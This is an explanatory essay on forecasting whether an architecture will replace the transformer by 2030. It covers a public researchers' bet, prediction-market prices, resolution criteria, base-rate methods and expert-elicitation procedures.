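Two researchers have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, the chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet that it will, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech who also worked at the AI company Hugging Face, bet that it won't. The bet is still open.

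Rush told Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview for a Stanford course, that he took his side because of S4, a state-space model that was doing well on various tasks. He wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in their core structure was different. Code from 2017 was still close to what people were running, and he wondered whether that would still be true in another five years.

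Even so, Rush already expected to lose. Training a very large model means planning years ahead, he said, so developers avoid major changes even when a better design may exist. He also described a loop in which chip designers build for the transformer because it works, making it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

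After the transformer and an early successor, BERT, appeared, researchers published countless small modifications, yet developers still largely use the original design. Frankle makes this point in a summary of his interview with redpointai, a venture capital firm's AI channel. He thinks the transformer's inventors happened on a design that works unusually well. Good architectures are very hard to find, he argues, and it took roughly a generation to get from the previous leading design, a recurrent network called the LSTM, to the transformer. He considers it ahistorical to believe that something is about to "blow the Transformer out of the water." Although he felt very good about the bet, he concedes that nobody scaled up LSTMs in the same way, so the transformer's lead may partly reflect where people put their effort.

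Some of their arguments have held up better than others. Moonshot rebuilt three-quarters of the attention layers in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, a bolder change than Rush expected from any large developer. Gu later co-created Mamba, and NVIDIA's models now include descendants of S4, though alongside attention layers. The wager has no rule for who wins if a hybrid leads.

Neither man appears to have said publicly whether hybrids count as transformers. A trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the prediction market that follows the bet, reported asking Rush, who said that mixture-of-experts models count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion, Rush wasn't sure that a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count as something new, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. The judges also may not know what the leading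 closed models contain.

### Why forecasts of the wager differ

will_aldred and elifland, in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, put almost the same proposition to forecasters on Metaculus. The community forecast was 72% in October 2024, from 13 people. It rose to 90% on Metaculus by February 2025, from 16 people, and reached 98% on Metaculus by about November 2025, from 20.

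Manifold's traders have been much less confident, with a price of 64% in April 2026. The readings closest in date are from August 2025, when Metaculus showed 92% and Manifold 56%.

Based on the wording, the wager should have a higher probability than the Metaculus question, the opposite of the actual gap. Metaculus forecasters consider "transformer models", whereas the wager covers anything "Transformer-like", which is easier to satisfy.

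The wait for a payout explains part of the gap between Manifold's 56% and Metaculus's 92%. A Manifold trader who buys "yes" shares ties up play money until the market resolves, which in August 2025 was more than 16 months away. If she agreed with the 92% figure but wanted a return of 10% a year, she would pay at most 0.92/1.1^1.375, or about 81%. For her limit to fall to 56%, she would have to want 43% a year, which seems high for play money when other markets don't reliably offer anything close to that.

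Uncertainty about hybrids could explain more. A trader might be sure that either an ordinary transformer or a hybrid will lead, give each a 50% chance, and think Frankle and Rush are equally likely to rule either way on a hybrid. Her probability for "yes" would be 50% + 25% = 75%. Allowing for the wait, she would pay about 66%, which is within ten points of the actual price, and she could still agree with Metaculus forecasters about the technology. On the market page, one trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid, and another replied that it would count as a transformer, but neither decides the outcome.

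Both crowds are also small. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the Manifold price rose by eight points while the number of traders went from 126 to 129. Total trading rose from about 23,000 units of play money to about 25,000, and every new user starts with 1,000 units, so a few people could have caused the entire rise in price. The 98% on Metaculus comes from only 20 forecasters. However, 65 people had forecast its older question about whether transformer-derived designs would lead in December 2025, and they also gave a high probability, 90%.

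Some of the gap may be real disagreement. In October 2025, ten traders on Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave a 63% chance that the model would be transformer-like, under a definition that lists the permitted components. This is close to the wager's 64%. The two markets may share traders, but the similarity suggests that Manifold's users do take a change of architecture more seriously. At least one has since sold his "no" shares because he now expects researchers to neglect architecture in favour of better reinforcement learning.

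The Metaculus figure looks closer to the truth, judging by the open models. All seven models in the table contain attention layers, and "Transformer-like" is broad enough to cover them. Rush would probably win only if he and Frankle agreed that hybrids are not transformer-like, or if a closed laboratory revealed something very different.

### Forecasts under other definitions

Other Manifold markets have more explicit rules but even fewer traders. In April 2026, six traders on *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* put the probability at 15%. The market covers four fields (language, computer vision, multimodal learning and time-series forecasting), and a shift to a hybrid with transformer components does not count as a loss of dominance.

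A 15% chance that the transformer loses its dominance implies an 85% chance that it stays dominant through 2027. That is higher than the 64% on the wager in the same month, even though the transformer has to stay dominant for an extra year. The explicit rule on hybrids or the wider range of fields may explain the difference, but six people could also simply have misjudged the probability.

In Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, by contrast, a "significant fusion" of the transformer with other components can count as a new architecture. The new model must also match ordinary transformers on most tasks and be much better in some important respect. Twenty traders gave this a 27% chance by the end of 2026. An automated account that bought "yes" shares cited hybrids as the leading candidates, including an NVIDIA model in which Mamba-2 blocks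 replaced 92% of the attention layers. This market had the higher probability despite its earlier deadline, which makes sense if traders thought a hybrid might be enough.

Only Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* has a date in 2030. Its traders estimate the chance that the best AI system will be recognisable as a slight modification of 2024's language models. In November 2025 they put it at 80% for 1 January 2027 and 52% for 1 January 2030, which leaves a 48% chance of something new by then. The market's creator counts diffusion and state-space models as new and will judge other cases by whether the core idea is recognisable. Four people had traded, with 72 units of play money between them, so the 48% is little more than one or two people's opinion.

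### Two sets of criteria

A question for 2030 should rely on what the layers do, since names can mislead. The market Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* shows the problem. A model counts as a transformer there if attention layers do most of the work of moving information between tokens, and linear attention qualifies as attention. Under that rule every such layer in Kimi K3 is attention, so K3 is a transformer. Nemotron 3 Ultra is presumably not, because four-fifths of its layers are Mamba-2, even though Mamba-2 and linear attention use closely related equations. (The price fell from 51% on Manifold to 44% within three weeks of February 2026.)

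A broad definition of the transformer, which includes hybrids, could read:

An architecture shift has happened if, on 31 December 2030, at least three of the five leading general-purpose models are not transformers. The five are the highest-scoring models on a capability index named in advance, counting only one model per developer and only models whose design is public by 30 June 2031. A model is a transformer if attention layers make up at least 5% of the layers that pass information between tokens. An attention layer stores separate entries for other tokens or small groups of tokens, scores them, and mixes them according to the scores. This includes full, sliding-window, sparse and compressed attention, but not linear attention, state-space or other recurrent layers, which keep only a running summary. A model's training method and the order in which it generates tokens do not affect its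 classification.

For a narrow definition, which excludes most hybrids, only the threshold changes:

> A model is a transformer if attention layers make up more than half of the layers that pass information between tokens.

Current models come out as follows:

| Models | Share of attention layers | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, Step-5 Preview, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Muse Spark Open | 100% | transformer | transformer |
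| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24–26% | transformer | not a transformer |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20% | transformer | not a transformer |
| Ling 2.6 | 12.5% | transformer | not a transformer |
| xLSTM 7B | 0% | not a transformer | not a transformer |

The choice of definition affects whether the shift counts as having already happened. In Raschka's catalogue, the five leading developers are Xiaomi, StepFun, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, and the top models of the last three are hybrids. Under the narrow definition, a judge using that catalogue today would say that the shift had already happened. That result is fragile, because DeepSeek is only 0.3 points behind Alibaba, and overtaking it would reduce the number of hybrids in the top five to two. Under the broad definition the count is zero, and no attention-free model is close to the top five.

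A forecaster using the narrow definition is therefore estimating whether hybrids will keep a position they seem to have reached. Under the broad definition, she is estimating whether developers will switch to models that use almost no attention, which no leading developer has publicly done yet. The broad definition is stricter, so its probability can't be higher than the narrow definition's. The running example, an architecture shift by 31 December 2030 with a starting probability of 20%, uses the broad definition.

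The judge checks the rankings only on the final day, because a brief lead is weak evidence of replacement. On current scores, K3 had the highest score in the catalogue from late July until 20 September, when StepFun passed it by 0.1 points. Close results also need a default. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, anything too close to call counts in the transformer's favour, and the same rule would work here for a tie for fifth place.

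The 5% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It prevents a single leftover attention layer among a hundred others from blocking a "yes", and it is well below the attention share of every model in the table that uses attention. But counting layers ignores how much each one contributes. If the few attention layers in a hybrid accounted for most of its performance, the narrow definition would exaggerate the change.

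Some real innovations would not count as an architecture shift under either definition. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs the same 48 attention layers four times, which substantially changes how information moves through the network, but it is still a transformer. LeCun's alternative to next-token prediction could also succeed without a shift, since researchers have built versions of it from transformer layers.

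Leaving out undisclosed designs is the most serious compromise. A closed laboratory could abandon attention in 2028 without disclosing it and lead the field for two years, and the answer would be "no" unless developers with public designs had done the same. Including undisclosed designs would require a judge to guess how closed models are built, and forecasters would have to predict that guess.

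## Setting a starting probability from past cases

Forecasters need a starting probability before they ask for anyone's opinion, and they usually get it by counting similar past events. There are very few past architecture shifts to count. Deep learning took off around 2012, and in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026 the leading architecture for language has changed once, when the transformer replaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM. That change fits the broad definition because the transformer dropped recurrence altogether, whereas today's hybrids are only a partial change.

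### A constant yearly rate

The simplest model assumes that a replacement is equally likely at any time, however long ago the last one happened. If replacements happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability of at least one in the next t years is

P = 1 − exp(−r × t)

The term exp(−r × t) is the probability that no replacement happens. It comes from cutting the period into many tiny intervals and multiplying the probabilities of no replacement in each one.

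One replacement in 15 years gives r = 1/15. Over the four years that remain, the formula gives 1 − exp(−4/15), or 23%.

A rate based on one event is extremely uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval for one event in 15 years runs from about one replacement every 590 years to one every 2.7 years, which gives a probability between 0.7% and 77% over four years. The estimate also depends on the starting year and on what counts as a replacement. Starting in 1997, the year of the LSTM, gives one replacement in about 30 years and a four-year probability of 12%. Counting hybrids as a second replacement since 2012 would give 41%, but the broad definition rules that out.

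### How long a new design takes to spread

The 23% doesn't account for the time between invention and adoption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assembled a dataset of published language models. Its first "decoder-only" transformer, the type that GPT models use, dates from 2018, a year after the original transformer paper. Ho and colleagues associate OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 with a growing emphasis on making models larger over changing their design. The transformer therefore took about two years to go from a paper to the model that set the field's direction. Ho and colleagues call the transformer "dominant" without saying when it became so, and it might have taken longer to meet a stricter test, such as use in three of the five leading models.

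If a successor also needs two years to spread, someone has to invent it by the end of 2028. That leaves two years, so the formula gives 1 − exp(−2/15), or 12%.

But this assumes that nobody has invented the successor yet. A two-year delay moves the window for invention from 2027–2030 to 2025–2028, which is just as long. The window shrinks to two years only if the forecaster can rule out every design published since the start of 2025, which she can't do with much confidence. So I would treat 12% as a low estimate. The delay could also be much longer than two years. S4, the state-space model, was promising enough by 2022 for Rush to bet on a successor to the transformer, and four years later no attention-free model is near the top of the rankings.

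### Laplace's rule of succession

Another method starts from how long the transformer has lasted. It uses a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown probability of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each failure then makes the high values less plausible.

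Here each year is a trial and a replacement is a success. After n years without one, the probability of a replacement in the next year is 1/(n + 2). The probability of getting through k more years without one is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1)

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so the probability of at least one replacement is

P = k/(n + k + 1)

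No architecture has replaced the transformer in the nine years since 2017. With n = 9 and k = 4, the probability of a replacement in the next four years is 4/14, or 29%. Counting in months gives a similar result (48/157, or 31%).

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Researchers had tried to build AGI for 64 years, from 1956 to 2020, without success, which gave a probability of about 20% that they would succeed by 2036. He then rejected the result, mainly because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. The assumption is just as odd for the transformer. At the end of 2017, Laplace's rule would have given the new design a 50% chance of losing its place within a year and an 80% chance of losing it within four. Nine years of evidence have lowered the estimate considerably, but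 the high starting probability still inflates the 29%.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the probability for the first year. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some knowledge of comparable technologies but no detailed view of how the research is going. If the first-year probability is 1/X, his preferred version of the model gives

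P = k/(X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2. For any X, the model gives roughly even odds of success within the first X years. To choose X for AGI, Davidson compared other ambitious technologies and preferred values between 100 and 1,000. With X = 300 and a count starting in 1956, the model gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036.

Replacing an architecture is much easier than building AGI, so X should be far smaller. The LSTM was 20 years old when the transformer paper came out. A forecaster who takes that 20-year gap as typical sets X = 20 and gets 4/32, or 12.5%. If she thinks the field now moves about twice as fast, she might set X = 10, which gives 4/22, or about 18%.

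The forecaster also has to decide when to start counting. Davidson starts roughly when serious effort began, because failure before then is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. He mainly uses 1956 for AGI, but also tries 2000. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With X = 100, the same move raises it only from 9% to 12%, because removing 44 years of failure changes the estimate less if the forecaster already expected a long wait.

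Arguably, few people looked seriously for a replacement for the transformer until it was dominant. If the search began in 2022, it has failed for only four years. Laplace's rule then gives 44% instead of 29%, and the version with X = 10 gives 24% instead of 18%.

Yearly trials are artificial. *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, explains that the model treats each calendar year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials need not be real, because the model amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort required. That seems adequate here, since a forecaster can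 have an opinion about how long a leading architecture usually lasts without believing that researchers get one attempt a year.

### Choosing 20%

The methods give these results for an architecture shift by the end of 2030:

| Method | Four years remaining | Two years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, one replacement in 15 years | 23% | 12% |
| Constant rate, one replacement in 30 years | 12% | 6% |
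| Laplace's rule, nine years without a replacement | 29% | 17% |
| Semi-informative prior, X = 10 | 18% | 10% |
| Semi-informative prior, X = 20 | 12.5% | 7% |

The running example starts from 20%, a round figure within the range of the first column. The calculations give no reason to prefer it to 15% or 25%. It is lower than the result of Laplace's rule, which assumes too high a chance in the first year, and higher than the two-year figures, which assume that no successor exists yet.

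### Jumps in other technologies

Because there are so few architectures to count, one option is to look at technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* collected 21 case studies and examined 38 trends in them for sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 100 units at once, that would be a 100-year jump.

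Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of 100 years or more. Of the 88 jumps in total, 39 were of 100 years or more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported only ten events that were both that large and a clear break from the previous trend.

These numbers may overstate how common jumps are, because the AI Impacts researchers had no formal procedure for selecting cases and were explicitly trying to find discontinuous ones (AI Impacts, 2019). The project says its results may serve as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends (AI Impacts, 2015, updated until 2021). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, compared with AI Impacts' finding of at least one large, clear jump in 32% of trends. It also considers that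 perhaps only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%.

The 32% covers the whole length of each trend, so it would not be a yearly rate even if it were unbiased. If we assume the typical trend covered a century, 32% would correspond to about 0.4% a year, or 1.5% over four years.

The events don't match either breakthrough very well. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, AI Impacts' lowest threshold, ten years of progress, is 15 halvings, or a factor of about 33,000. Even an overnight thousandfold gain in compute efficiency would fall short, because it would represent less than seven years of progress. An architecture shift might not show up as a jump at all if the new design was only slightly better or cheaper. The AI Impacts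 study is good evidence that technologies sometimes leap ahead of their trends, but I would not use it to set the starting figure for an architecture shift.

### A starting figure for sample efficiency

Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, which found that the sample efficiency of the best reinforcement learning systems doubled every 5 to 18 months on Atari games and simulated control tasks. At those rates, a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, takes between 17 months and five years. If the same rates held for text, a tenfold gain by 2030 would roughly continue the trend.

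There is no comparable record for text at the scale the resolution criteria require. Laplace's rule is little help because its result depends heavily on the start date. If the count starts in 2024, when Llama 3 reached that scale, two years have passed without success and the rule gives 4/7, or 57%. If it starts in 2012, the rule gives 4/19, or 21%. A better starting point for the tenfold threshold is the fivefold and tenfold gains in small experiments, together with the cost of repeating those experiments with a trillion tokens.

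### One large change and many small ones

Counting a single replacement since 2012 might understate how often breakthroughs happen. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, researchers may be making important discoveries all the time. Whether they are depends on where those savings came from.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the computation that LSTMs, transformers with 2017-style components and modern transformers needed to reach the same loss. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The difference between old and new transformers was modest and stayed about the same as the models grew. The gap between LSTMs and transformers widened, with the LSTM needing 7.9 times as much computation to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

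The widening follows from the fitted curves, which have the form

loss − floor = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra computation helps the transformer more. On these fits, its advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. Extending the curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an advantage of 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's.

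They estimate that all the innovations they considered had together produced a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Most of the rest came from a better way of dividing computation between model size and data, and from several small improvements. If they are right, one architectural change produced most of the gain, and researchers have since mostly been exploiting it at larger scale.

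The 352-fold figure is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, objects that the estimates extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations. Gundlach and colleagues' own sensitivity test supports his concern, because changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs less thoroughly than transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap between them.

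Other methods produce lower estimates of the transformer's gain. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 published language models and estimated the gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is around 20% of all algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. However, in their formula the transformer reduces loss by the same percentage at every scale, so they could hardly have detected an advantage that grows with scale. They also cite an earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less computation. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a similar figure to Ho's paper itself.) The 61-fold figure is close to the 77-fold estimate for 2017, which makes me think 7.2 is too low for large models, though it doesn't confirm the 352-fold estimate.

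Progress since 2019 has come from other sources. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) reports an experiment that combined each year's public training data with each year's published model recipe. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used small runs and started with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The results are still consistent with one big change in architecture followed by smaller refinements.

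Rapid progress in efficiency therefore gives little reason to raise the 20%. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The sequence becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Developers were only enlarging an old invention, but a forecaster could see the 63% and expect a stream of new ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related problem with three well-known estimates, whose halving times of six to eight months seem to confirm each other but measure different things.

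### When the research itself changes

All these calculations assume that coming years will resemble past years. Davidson allowed for growth in research by redefining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computation used to develop the largest systems. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation, because he expected both inputs to grow unusually fast. After averaging several versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

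If research grows at a steady percentage rate, counting by percentage increases gives the same probability as counting years. But if growth speeds up, so that the next four years bring as much proportional growth in architecture research as eight ordinary years did, the probability with X = 10 rises from 18% to 8/26, or 31%.

Counting absolute amounts of computation would give a badly wrong estimate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If total training computation grows fourfold a year, more than 99% of all the computation used by the end of 2030 is still to come. Giving each unit of computation an equal chance of producing a new architecture would therefore make a shift by 2030 almost certain, but the same reasoning in 2022 would have made one almost certain by 2026.

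More research also helps only if people direct it at architectures, and laboratories could instead put new staff and computers into data or reinforcement learning. A promising design might also go unnoticed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, so finding it might require an expensive run that looks unlikely to succeed. Automated researchers could test far more designs, but Sarma and colleagues describe a view that current systems can't make the conceptual leap to a new architecture.

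The next shift might not resemble the last one. Developers of hybrid models could cross the broad definition's threshold by removing a few more attention layers with each release, leaving forecasters no single invention to count.

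## Asking experts for small probabilities

The starting figure of 20% for an architecture shift came from counting past cases, so it leaves out what researchers know about the designs now competing with the transformer. Forecasters add that knowledge through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know a subject. The structure is needed because answers depend heavily on how a question is asked. In one survey of AI researchers, a change of format halved the estimated wait for a technology. In a survey of the public, another change cut the median probability by a factor of 750,000.

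### Running a panel

An organiser estimating the probability of the architecture shift would first recruit people who disagree. Researchers who work on state-space models know the alternatives to attention best, but many of them presumably chose that work because they expect it to succeed. The panel would also need engineers who have trained large transformers, chip designers, people who help decide what a laboratory trains next, and perhaps some superforecasters.

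Every expert gets the same briefing, which includes the resolution criteria and the attention shares of current models. The organiser has to decide whether to include the 20% figure. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen (anchoring), so she might hold it back until the second round.

Each panellist then writes down a probability and the reasons for it in private, so that the most eminent panellist doesn't influence the others' answers. The organiser circulates the reasons without names, and the panellists answer again, still in private. One panellist may have learned from the reasons how long it takes to redesign a chip, and another may have realised that she had misread the 5% threshold.

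The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the panellists apart. The organiser sends everyone the median, the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) and a summary of the reasons, then invites people outside that range to explain their answers. The organiser repeats the round until the answers settle, though they may settle only because people drift towards the median.

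In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each panellist first gives a lowest plausible probability, then a highest, then a best estimate. This order is meant to make people consider evidence on both sides before they choose a number. The panellists then see one another's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up different readings of the question but doesn't push for agreement. After a second private round of estimates, the organiser averages the best estimates.

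In Cooke's classical model, the organiser tests experts by asking them, alongside the real question, about quantities whose true values she knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance.

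Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. All ten true values fall inside the first expert's ranges, five on each side of her middle estimates. Only four fall inside the second expert's ranges, two on each side of his middle estimates, while three fall below his ranges and three above. By the usual approximation, her calibration score is about 0.55 and his is about 0.002. The organiser multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. This favours the second expert, but rarely by enough to offset a 300-fold difference. The products become the experts' weights in the combined answer, and anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

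For an architecture shift, the test questions could ask about the share of attention layers in models due out within months. It isn't clear that skill on those questions would carry over to an event four years away. The model's standard form also asks for quantities, so the organiser would have to ask for the year of the shift. An expert who thinks the shift may never happen can't honestly name a year by which they are 95% sure it will have happened. IDEA seems better suited to a small panel and a yes-or-no event, with test questions as a supplement.

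Coherence, or how well a person's answers obey the rules of probability, is easier to test. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues cite earlier findings that giving more weight to coherent forecasters can improve accuracy. An expert would fail the test by rating a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency as more likely than a tenfold one, or an architecture shift as more likely under the broad definition of the transformer than under the narrow one. The broad definition counts hybrids as transformers, so fewer changes qualify as a shift.

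### What discussion achieves

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large version of this procedure in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about extinction and other catastrophes. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

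Forecasts of extinction caused by AI before 2100 were among the few that converged somewhat. The experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that he puts little weight on even this change because other events at the time could have moved the forecasts (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

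Some of the exchanges he describes were unproductive. One participant would cite a published estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster would reply that it was only one philosopher's opinion. Others were productive because someone pointed out a fact that another person had overlooked. The tournament took place on an online platform with no required meetings and nobody to examine particular disagreements, so better moderation might have helped. But in a later project, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the risk from AI. Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their views barely converged.

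A second round is therefore most useful for catching mistakes and misreadings. If state-space researchers and transformer engineers still disagree after it, the organiser should report both groups' numbers. She would also have little basis for favouring experts over superforecasters, or the reverse, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they performed about equally well on 38 near-term questions.

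### Percentages and one-in-X answers

The 750,000-fold change comes from the same tournament. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates to give probabilities as percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten reference events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate became 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

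The institute had changed both the format and the list of examples, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The format alone may have some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less likely than "1 in 20", so someone expressing a given level of worry might choose a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" format. But that research is about how people read probabilities, and it gives no reason to expect a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude.

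The examples probably affected the answers more than the format did. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest reference events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger told Rodriguez that these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. An organiser could separate the effects of format and examples by dividing respondents into four groups, using each format with and without the examples.

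Reference events can also make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings were probably more common and moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the right answer of about 1 in 50,000. One success is weak evidence, and the institute had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. Experts may be less easily swayed, since many had considered views beforehand, but nobody knows how much less.

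A forecast near 20% should be fairly safe from this problem because people have everyday experience of such chances. A forecast for the thousandfold gain in sample efficiency is more at risk. An expert who writes "1%" may mean one chance in a hundred, or may have picked the smallest whole number. The organiser could ask whether the gain is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack (1 in 52), rolling three sixes with three dice (1 in 216), or tossing ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024). She could then restate the answer in the other format and ask whether the expert still agrees. If the list runs from likely to very unlikely and the expert picks the bottom option, the expert may want a lower probability than the list offers.

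### Years, probabilities, tasks and jobs

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and tested how the wording of questions affected the answers. For questions about timing, they asked half the respondents how likely an event was to happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

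The two versions produced different curves, though they would have matched if people held a settled view of the future. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar effect among 296 researchers in 2019, with fixed probabilities producing timelines 57% shorter.

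This could easily distort a forecast for 2030. If the yearly rate is constant, a 50% point 34 years away implies an 8% chance within four years, and one 17 years away implies 15%. Neither format is known to be more accurate, and Grace and colleagues combined the two in their main results. Fixed years are the natural format for an architecture shift because the forecast has a deadline, but the organiser could also ask each panellist when the probability will reach 10% and 50%. A panellist who gives the shift a 20% chance by 2030 but says the probability will first reach 10% in 2035 has contradicted herself, and can decide which answer she believes.

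In the same survey, changing the subject from tasks to occupations produced a much larger gap. Respondents collectively put the 50% point at 2047 for all tasks and at 2116 for all occupations. That is surprising, since an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job or come close.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could well make full automation seem further off.

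An organiser could ask experts for the probability that another architecture will replace the transformer, or for the probability that the transformer will keep its lead. If both questions use the same resolution criteria, the two probabilities must add up to 100%. But the first wording may make experts think of particular rivals, while the second may remind them of the transformer's long record. Giving each version to half the panel would show how much the wording matters before anyone relies on the result.

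### What the experts are forecasting

The 2023 survey also included a task related to sample efficiency, which was to beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, about a sixth of what EfficientZero V2 gets. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. But "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. The probability that a result is feasible will usually be higher than the probability that someone publishes it. The survey estimate also can't be used to answer the sample-efficiency question for 2030, because that question concerns text and requires an independent team to confirm the gain.

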